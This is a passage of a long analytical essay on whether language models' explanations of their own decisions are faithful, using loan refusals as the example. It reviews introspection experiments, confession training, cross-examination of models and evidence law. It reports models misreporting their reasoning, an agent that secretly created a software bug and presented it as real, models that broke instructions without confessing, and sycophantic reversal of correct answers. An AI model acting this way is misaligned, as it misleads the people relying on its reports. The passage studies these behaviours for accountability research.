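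They also estimated how much of the shortfall inconsistency could explain. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested, would achieve a gain of only 78%, because the model sometimes departs from its usual answer. The actual gain was 36%, so inconsistency accounts for some of the shortfall but not most of it.

Some of the objections also count against the explanations themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that if an explanation cites certain words as the reason for a decision and the decision stays the same without them, this can be a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. Similarly, if removing a comma turns a refusal into an approval, "income too low for the amount" was at best part of the reason. A lending decision that depends on a comma is also a more urgent problem for the bank than how to measure faithfulness.

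### What an average means for one refusal

With GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors correctly predicted about 82 of every 100 similar cases, up from about 73. That average is useful to a developer choosing between models, but an officer dealing with one refusal needs to know whether the explanation for that refusal is true. The officer can't tell this from the average or from the explanation's wording. A misleading explanation can be as fluent as any other, as the driving dilemma shows.

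Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and leave open whether the results would hold for models that have one.

The officer can still test the explanation by submitting altered versions of this application, each more than once because the answers may vary. If the model keeps refusing at every plausible income but approves the original application when it is changed only to say that the applicant owns a home, the explanation was wrong in this case, even if the model's explanations are usually accurate.

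Scoring a whole explanation is much harder. Even with 50 answers to each version of the medical question, Matton and colleagues scored GPT-4o's explanations at 0.13, with a plausible range from −0.37 to 0.58. They couldn't tell whether the explanations were moderately faithful or misleading. A patient or loan applicant asking about one decision would have far less evidence for judging an explanation.

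## Whether a model can know its own reasons

Suppose a language model refuses a loan and correctly explains that it did so because the income was too low for the amount. It may have privileged access to its own processing and have described it. It may have inferred the reason from the visible text, meaning the application, its own answer and anything it wrote before answering. Or it may have repeated the reason banks usually give.

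For an ordinary refusal, it hardly matters whether the model repeated the usual reasons, inferred a reason from the text, or had access to its real reason. But a model that repeats the usual reasons will be wrong whenever its real reason is unusual, such as refusing an applicant for renting a flat, and the bank most needs to know about those refusals. Inference from the text could catch some of them, but another model or a careful employee could make the same inference, so the model's explanation would give the bank something it couldn't get elsewhere only if the model had access to its real reason.

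Experiments can help separate these possibilities. If the explanation stays the same when the facts driving the decision change, the model is probably repeating a stock reason. If another model explains the decision equally well after reading the same text, there is no need to assume that the first model has access to its own reasons. The most direct test is to alter the model's internal activity without changing the text, and see whether its explanation changes to match.

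*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) builds these ideas into a definition. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, but not through the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before describing it. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love", then asking what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. The answer would be accurate, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself before saying the word.

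### How well people know their own reasons

The proposal compares the model to a colleague, and colleagues are often wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

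Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing what did. They described a study in which students assessed a job applicant after reading a file whose details varied, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. For most of their judgements, the students' accounts of what had influenced them bore little relation to the measured effects, but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. When Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, explanations from other models did almost as well as a model's own.

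In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Explanations of real and false choices were similarly detailed, emotional and certain.

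Later critics questioned how much these experiments prove. Newell and Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that the shoppers probably inspected the stockings from left to right and favoured the last pair if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have affected only the order of inspection, so the shoppers who denied choosing by position would have been right. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap 80% of the time.

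The type of decision matters too. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, with colleagues (2026), say in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that people can genuinely introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step reasoning. A loan officer who has worked through an application line by line is therefore more likely to know the reasons for the decision than a shopper who chose stockings at a glance.

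People's unreliability is a limited defence of the model. If a bank accepts explanations from employees who may be reconstructing their reasons, it can't reject a model's merely because the model may be doing the same. But the same evidence suggests that asking a colleague why was never a dependable way to find out, which weakens the comparison between the model and a colleague. A colleague's reason is useful partly because it commits them to something. If an officer refuses one applicant for low income and approves the next on the same income, a supervisor can object, so the officer has a motive to be consistent. GPT-5.2 had no such motive when it departed from its stated principle in the driving dilemma.

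### How Claude added 36 and 59

The argument that a language model can't know its own reasons starts from how it produces text. Advait Sarkar, whom Herrewijnen and colleagues cite, argues that the same process produces both a prediction and its explanation, and that this process has no information about how the prediction was made. Lindsey adds that the training data contain many examples of people describing their thoughts, so a model can sound introspective whether or not it is.

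Sarkar's argument doesn't settle the matter, because a language model writing each new word can use both the earlier text and internal results it computed while processing that text. Information about how it reached a decision could therefore still be available when someone asks for an explanation. Only experiments can show whether the model uses that information.

In one well-known case, a model apparently did not know its own reasons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model did two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and found that the sum must end in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

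When the researchers asked the model how it had added the two numbers, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in the calculation they had traced.

The schoolbook method does give 95, so the model's description justified the answer but did not explain how the model reached it. The model probably described the schoolbook method because people have written it down many times, whereas it learned its own method during training, and its training data probably contained no description of that method. An outsider who saw only the sum and the answer would also have guessed the schoolbook method.

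Dehaene and Naccache compare this case to choice blindness, though they caution that the similarity isn't yet well documented. The case is one small example from an old model, and the tracing method only approximates what the model does. The model's description of carrying might have been true if it had written out those steps before answering, because they could then have determined the answer.

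### Predicting its own answers

Experiments on self-prediction provide better evidence for access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions about the first. The first model's predictions were more accurate, although both had learned from the same behaviour, so it seems to have used information that the records didn't contain.

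This may still not be the kind of information a loan officer wants. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model could have predicted its answer by silently running the same computation and reading off the result. A model that did this with a loan application could correctly predict that it would refuse without being able to identify the reasons. Binder and colleagues also got these results only on simple tasks and had no success with more complex ones.

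Other experiments have found that models have no advantage in reporting on themselves. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other, similar models.

In another case, a model wrote a sentence and then seemed able to report whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts a later study showing that these reports followed the style of the sentence and not the actual setting, so anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

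A test can also seem to require access to a model's internal activity when it doesn't. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which Llama models read short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby "I hated her". The experimenters had sorted the descriptions into two groups according to the model's internal activity, and after seeing some examples the model could often say which group a new description belonged to. But the groups also reflected whether the action was wrong, which the model could tell from the words, so it could succeed without knowing its own activity. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the groups and the descriptions' meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group. In another version of the task, a simple classifier that saw only the input words did as well as the model.

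With loans, too, it would be easy to mistake a model's correct guess about its reasons for knowledge of them. If a model correctly reports that low income influenced its refusals, this shows that it has access to its reasons only if income wasn't already the obvious guess.

### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by planting a concept in the model's internal activity that isn't in the text. He found the pattern of activity for a word such as "dust" by recording the model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added the pattern to the model's activity while it read the question and answered, and in others he added nothing.

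When Lindsey added the pattern at the best strength and layer (stage of processing), Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected word in about 20% of trials. He counted only trials in which it reported an injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models he tested reported one. Injecting the same patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

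In most trials, though, the model failed. When Lindsey injected "ocean", it once denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When it did name the right word, it often also described what the injection felt like, but Lindsey warns that it may have made up these details. In another 50 trials, he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts. Only two of its answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

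Another of his experiments more closely resembles questioning someone about a decision. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as though the model had said it, and then asked whether it had meant to. The model said it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The model had apparently used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own. Most participants in the photograph experiment did not manage a comparable check, but the result also means that a researcher could make the model claim a choice it had never made.

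*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) examined how much a model detects by repeating the injection experiment with large models whose weights are public. These models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify what, and when they guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things such as an apple.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting injections by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, often reported these as injected thoughts. The models still couldn't distinguish prompts from injections when "the text was manipulated" was one of the available answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting only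 that something is unusual. They couldn't run the test on Lindsey's models, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection.

Later work has strengthened the case that models' reports are connected in some way to their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues, found that models detect injections under many different prompts without false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant role it learned in the later stages of training, so those stages seem to bring the ability out. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, varied where in it the injection occurred, and also found evidence that models' reports depend on their internal state.

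Models therefore seem to have some access to their internal activity, but detecting an injected thought doesn't show that a model can explain a refusal. An injected thought stands out because it isn't part of the model's normal operation. A tendency to refuse people who rent would be, so the model might have nothing unusual to report.

### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tried to find out which parts of its own processing a model can report. They looked for patterns of internal activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each word, they calculated how small changes in activity affect the chance of the model saying it, averaged over a thousand texts. Averaging picks out patterns the model could report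 in many situations, not only ones that happen to produce the word in a single sentence. These patterns form what they call the J-space, which accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "soccer", and when they swapped this pattern for the one for rugby, it answered "rugby". To test whether the J-space was special, they split the model's full pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% or 7% of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside it.

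The same patterns also affected the model's reasoning. Given the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8, and the pattern for "spider" appeared along the way although the word was not in the text. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. If the model had said it was thinking of a spider in the first case or an ant in the second, it would have been reporting something that determined its answer. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model's explanation of itself could be true because the model has access to its own reasoning.

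But the model does a great deal without using the J-space. In one experiment it continued a passage whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines in roughly the right place. No number appeared in the J-space while it did this, and interfering with the J-space numbers had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. The same interference changed that answer to 65.

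The model could therefore use the length of the line without being ready to report it, and the question put the number into a form the model could report. Similarly, an applicant's renting might affect a loan decision through processing that the model doesn't report, and a question about renting might make the model work out a new answer that had no part in the decision. Nobody has shown that this happens with loans, but the possibility means that a model could have access to only some of its reasons and give an explanation that doesn't show which ones.

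The paper also helps explain the addition example. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. A model that reported going through 21 and 42 would have been right, but it might still describe the wrong method for adding 4 and 17. Reports of intermediate conclusions, such as "the applicant is a poor risk", seem most likely to be accurate. The model may be much less able to describe how it got from the application to that conclusion.

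Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how they are connected, and an explanation is mostly a claim about connections. They also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the central results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is still not convinced of some finer details, and he expects the method to miss some important concepts and wrongly flag others.

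### Training a model to report accurately

If models have some access to their own reasons but use it unreliably, training might improve their reports. But to reward accurate reports, a trainer needs to know the model's actual reasons, and for an ordinary decision nobody knows them.

One way to test whether a model can report its own reasons is to train known reasons into it. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different considerations. A model choosing between flats might, for example, learn to give natural light twice as much weight as quiet. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't report them accurately by repeating what people usually care about. The models' reports were accurate, and further training made them more so.

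Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been reporting stored knowledge of their own preferences, without monitoring each decision as they made it. Stored knowledge would still be useful to a bank that wanted to know how its model generally weighs income against loan size, but less useful to an applicant whose refusal was an exception to that pattern.

Another solution is to measure what goes on inside the model and use the measurements as an answer key. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained models to describe what particular internal patterns represent, what would happen if someone altered the internal activity, and which parts of the input had influenced an answer. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could also answer questions they hadn't seen. A model generally learned to explain itself better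 than another model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that a model needed much less training data to explain itself than another model needed to explain it.

This comes closest to what premise (3) requires, since it trains the model to report what the measurements show rather than what sounds right. But the explanations can be only as good as the measurements. A bank that trained its model to match attribution scores would first have to choose an attribution method, and a model trained on LIME's scores might confidently give a different main reason for the same decision from one trained on SHAP's.

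*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts that hadn't appeared in its training. This suggests that developers could give models some ability to report their internal states through training, but it doesn't show that the same model could say why it had refused a loan.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession, a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and kept it from affecting the reward for the original answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated on a test or ignored a rule.

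In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is calculated from all cases, including those in which the model behaved properly. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest, and OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. Removing the incentive to lie can't help a model report something it doesn't know about itself. The confessions also deal mainly with whether the model followed its instructions, not why it reached a decision.

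Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model to talk about its conduct can also change that conduct. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical considerations. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, it had to summarise a session in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. On a scale where 0 meant openly admitting this and 1 meant presenting the bug as real, the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "honest" that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22.

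A developer could therefore make a model's explanations more accurate by changing how the model decides rather than by improving its self-knowledge. A bank's model trained to say that it ignores whether applicants rent might start ignoring this. Or it might learn to say so while still refusing applicants because they rent. The bank would have to examine the model's decisions to find out which had happened.

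## What a model's answers under cross-examination show

People who doubt a colleague's explanation ask more questions, because a false account is hard to keep up. Questioning might also expose a model's bad explanation, even if the model has little access to its own reasons.

Suppose the loan officer asks the model that wrote "income too low for the amount" what income would have been enough. If the answer is 50,000 and the application lists 55,000, the explanation rests on a false premise. A later answer might contradict the explanation by stating that income hardly mattered. Or the reply might be that lenders consider many factors, which doesn't answer the question. The officer can spot any of these faults without knowing how the model works.

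A false explanation is much harder to expose when it is consistent. Suppose a model refuses a loan because the applicant rents their home, but gives the bank's cap on loans as the reason. Its answers about what the cap is and how far the application exceeds it can be accurate, so more questions about the cap would only make the explanation look better. A loan officer could ask whether the model would approve a smaller loan to the same applicant, but the model might wrongly predict that it would. Someone has to submit the smaller application to find out.

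### Questioning models about moral dilemmas

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested how well models defend their decisions under questioning. They used moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer, so they scored each model's defence of its verdict rather than the verdict itself.

The method relies on work by Douglas Walton and others, who catalogued common types of argument and the critical questions that go with each. Someone who argues from consequences, for example, should be able to say how likely those consequences are and whether others count against the action. Different questions would apply if a model's answer relied on a rule.

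The researchers gave nine models 200 dilemmas, and the models gave their verdicts in their own words. The researchers kept the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict separate from the justification it gave afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in each text and adapted the critical questions to the dilemma. The tested model answered these questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored its defence.

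The two judges considered whether the claims were reasonable to believe, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave enough reason to accept the conclusion. They applied these criteria to each answer and to the defence as a whole. A defence failed if it completely missed at least one criterion. The judging produced 6,778 sets of scores, of which 18.2% were failures.

| Model | Failures | Same type of argument before and after the verdict |
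|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Claude and Llama account for about two-thirds of the failures. Defences usually failed because the answers didn't give enough reason to accept the model's claims. Few failed because their claims were unreasonable, and hardly any because they were irrelevant. The answers with the weakest grounds were about as long as those with the strongest, but they used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often.

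Henselmans and colleagues take the results as evidence against the idea that a model's moral reasoning is a façade that collapses when someone challenges its individual steps. That seems fair as a claim about how well models argue, but a model's ability to answer the standard objections to an argument doesn't show that the argument determined its verdict. The researchers also note that the same models do badly on tests of whether their moral verdicts are consistent. GPT-5.2 might have defended its principle about not taking active measures very well and still abandoned it when someone swapped the men and women in the driving dilemma.

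### Reasoning before the verdict and justification after it

The type of argument changed between the reasoning and the justification in at least one dilemma in five for every model whose reasoning the researchers could examine. Models most often weighed an action against the values it would serve. This was the main argument in about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences doubled, from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for a reader. Anyone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often the models had reasoned from consequences.

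Some of these changes may matter less than they seem to. A text can contain several arguments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge of which was most prominent, so a small change of emphasis or an inconsistent label could count as a change of type. Even so, a bank should be concerned if its model considers an applicant's circumstances in one way and then gives the applicant a different kind of reason.

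The models also defended their reasoning better than their justifications, which is surprising because a justification is written for a reader. The difference was small, at most 0.032 for any model on a 0-to-1 scale when averaged over individual answers. Henselmans and colleagues think the justifications may leave out trade-offs and possible failures that the reasoning spells out.

The test may have favoured the reasoning, though. Once a model has given its verdict, it usually can't see its earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted the reasoning back into the conversation. A model defending its reasoning could therefore see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only that. The researchers say they can't rule out that this made the difference.

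For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary supplied by the company, which may not match the original. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so nobody outside OpenAI could compare it with the justification. The experiments with planted cues showed that even the full text of a model's reasoning may leave out what drove its decision.

### Qualifying a claim or abandoning it

Under questioning, a model may qualify an earlier claim or abandon it. For example, a model that had said an applicant's income was too low would be qualifying that claim if it added that this might depend on the applicant's other debts, and abandoning it if it said the income was adequate after all.

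The judges separately scored how steadily the model kept to its position in each defence. Henselmans and colleagues didn't count a low score as a failure, because changing one's mind can be a reasonable response to a good question. Only 144 defences, or 2.1%, got the lowest score, for contradicting themselves or abandoning the original argument. All of these also failed as a whole, but they made up only 12.4% of the failures in which individual answers gave too little reason for their claims. In most of the others, the model had qualified a claim that the questions challenged.

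Questioning therefore caught some plainly indefensible accounts, but mostly it produced hedging, which is harder to interpret. Walton and Krabbe thought that a dialogue becomes pointless if an arguer evades commitment whenever things get difficult or never concedes anything. Henselmans and colleagues think the models' hedging looks more like evasion than principled concession, but they acknowledge that their scoring shows only that a model narrowed its claim, not whether it was right to do so.

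Claude's failure rate illustrates the difficulty. Claude expressed doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" in 35% of its defences, compared with 17% for the other models. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous dilemmas, so some of this doubt may have been appropriate. A loan officer who admits that a refusal was a close call gives a better account than one who insists it was obvious. Henselmans and colleagues similarly note that a concession can be a step towards agreement when the person affected is there to accept or reject it, though the dilemmas involved no such person.

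The judging is another reason for caution. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people settled the rest. But the judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, so the models with the most failures also have the least certain scores. Llama's answers often didn't follow the required format, which left the judges scoring jumbled text. Claude judged its own defences and had also chosen the questions. GPT-5.4 found Claude's defences insufficient as a whole at about the same rate as Claude did, so Claude's poor results are probably not just due to self-judging.

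### Backing down from a correct answer

When a language model backs down under questioning, that is much weaker evidence that its first answer was wrong than it would be with a human colleague. Models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user even when the user is mistaken. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when someone simply asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by an average of 17%. It also cites evidence that the tendency comes partly from training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

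Laban's results are from 2024, but newer models are still easy to mislead. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models exercises along with incorrect suggestions, presented in three ways. The most misleading was a wrong answer with a full justification that one of the models had produced earlier. It reduced performance by an average of 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for the other two. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. An officer with a plausible but mistaken theory about a refusal might therefore persuade the model to agree with it.

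Findings differ on whether a challenge also helps models correct their mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges containing no new information, such as "are you sure?", made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. But *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect depends on how much a model can write before it answers again. Models with room to reason could use even an uninformative challenge to correct themselves. The two results may be compatible, since *Not One Belief* dealt with short factual answers.

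Training models never to back down wouldn't solve the problem. *Room to Reconsider* cites evidence that the internal patterns behind sycophancy are also involved in how models respond to users who are right, and it found a similar connection with self-correction. A bank that trained its model this way might protect its correct explanations, but an officer who found a real error would have more trouble getting the model to acknowledge it.

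Backing down can also be hard to recognise. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) counts cases where a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one separately from cases where it only becomes uncertain. Letting the models reason first made all three models tested less likely to become uncertain, but it didn't consistently make them less likely to switch to a wrong answer.

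A questioner can also mistake a model's disagreement for agreement. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that they often use indirect or affirmative wording that obscures their disagreement. An officer who says "so it was the income, then" might get a reply that opens by agreeing and corrects the officer two sentences later. Someone reading in a hurry could take this as confirmation.

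### Models that cross-examine each other

People tire of asking questions, so researchers have tried getting another model to do it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version inspired by cross-examination in court. One model made a factual claim, and a second questioned the first over several turns, looking for inconsistencies. The researchers reasoned that a false claim is likely to conflict with the model's other statements. On four sets of factual claims, their method detected errors better than the existing methods they compared it with, often by a wide margin.

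The models tested are now old, but cross-examination has a more basic limitation for accountability. A false claim about why a model refused a loan is connected to fewer other facts than a false claim about the world, so there are fewer ways to catch it in a contradiction. A second model could question the first for hours and find nothing inconsistent.

A related method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Henselmans and colleagues summarise research showing that debate can help judges find the correct answer in reading comprehension, mathematics and coding. These experiments assign one model a wrong answer to defend, which makes it less persuasive and more likely to concede. In other experiments, dishonest debaters avoided committing to a clear position and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case.

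Henselmans and colleagues' own method also has one model question another, but it needs no answer key. It can therefore be used for disputed decisions, such as whether a bank should lend to someone just over its cap. However, it can only assess how well the model defends its position. Neither their method nor debate tests whether the argument a model presents is the one that led to its decision.

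### What makes cross-examination work in court

Courtroom cross-examination depends on the witness as well as the lawyer's questions. A witness swears an oath and risks prosecution for lying, so inventing an answer is dangerous. The witness also usually remembers the event, so the lawyer can draw out facts that aren't in the documents. A loan officer might admit under questioning that the applicant's flat had bothered them, although they never wrote it down.

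A model faces no penalty for a false answer. How much it remembers is less clear, because it can reread everything still in the conversation and may have some access to its internal activity. But Henselmans and colleagues had to give the models their earlier reasoning before asking about it. If a bank doesn't keep that text, or its supplier encrypts it, the model will have to answer from the application and its own decision.

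Sycophancy also makes leading questions, one of the lawyer's main tools, unreliable. These questions suggest their own answers, and American courts usually let lawyers ask them of the other side's witnesses. If someone asked a model "you refused her because she rents, didn't you?", it might agree whether or not this was true.

The legal scholar Andrea Roth argues in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should test machine evidence in ways other than cross-examination. She describes a man charged with illegally re-entering the United States who said officers had arrested him in Mexico. The prosecution used a digital tack that Google Earth had placed on a map, north of the border. He objected that the tack was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The appeal court accepted that the tack would have been hearsay if a person had placed it, but treated the tack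 placed by Google Earth more like physical evidence.

Roth thinks this misses the similarity between machines and witnesses. A person's statement may mislead because the person is insincere, speaks ambiguously, forgets or misperceives. Machines don't have a dishonest character, but their programming or training can make them produce falsehoods, their output can be ambiguous, and their analysis can be wrong. She calls these "black box dangers", and a court that relies on a machine's claim needs some way to assess these dangers.

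She doesn't want to extend the hearsay rule to machines, partly because it is built around the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination. Instead, she suggests that developers test software before it is used in a case, and that the opposing side get access to it before trial. The opposing side could then run it with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical cases to an expert. They might also get its source code and records of its earlier outputs, which would serve the same purpose as a witness's previous statements. Calling a human expert doesn't always help, because an expert who only repeats the machine's output can make it seem that someone has examined the machine when nobody has.

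Unlike most of Roth's examples, such as breath-alcohol testers and DNA software, a language model can hold a conversation, but its replies come from the same source whose reliability is in doubt. An applicant's lawyer would probably learn more by resubmitting the application with a house in place of the flat than by questioning the model. The lawyer could also put the same question to many fresh copies of the model, each without access to the others' answers, which is impossible with a human witness. Source code would be less useful, since a language model's behaviour depends mainly on what it learned in training.

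Lawyers can still cross-examine the person who used a model. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Texas case about a deadly explosion, in which 3M's expert witness, an engineer, admitted to using ChatGPT extensively for his report. He produced about 350 pages of his chat history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The opposing lawyer later questioned him in front of the jury about his use of AI, and the jury assigned 30% of the fault to 3M. The lawyers had learned from him and his records how he wrote the report, without having to question ChatGPT.

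### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts have been considering a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's methods must be reliable, including any AI the expert relies on. It isn't clear that Rule 702 applies when a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through someone who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, doubts that the hearsay rule would cover such output either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

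In response, the committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same reliability standards as expert testimony, and released it for public comment in August 2025. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, critics worried that the rule would cover routine evidence such as surveillance footage, and that parties with little money couldn't afford the technical experts. Others feared that it would encourage people to offer AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this.

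In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to recommend it yet. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find it unreliable, although studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. The note also suggests that an opponent could challenge a system by showing that its earlier outputs were inconsistent, much as a lawyer might use a witness's earlier statements.

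The future of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is uncertain. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. At a committee meeting that October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

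Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would expand the hearsay rule to cover statements by AI, an approach that Roth and the committee rejected. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If another person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it. Under Bellin's proposal, courts could still admit some AI statements, using the hearsay framework to decide which ones.

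Bellin treats AI statements like those of an absent witness, while Rule 707 would treat some AI output like an expert's opinion. Under either approach, a bank offering its model's explanation as evidence could not rely on how well the model answered questions. Neither approach would change what the bank must tell an applicant outside court.

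## Whether the person asking can judge the answers

Proposed Rule 707 would have judges screen machine evidence before a jury relies on it. A loan officer who questions a model has nobody to screen its answers, so premise (4) requires the officer to tell good answers from bad ones.

Most experiments test only whether people notice a wrong decision, not whether they notice a false reason for it.

### A test with loan applications

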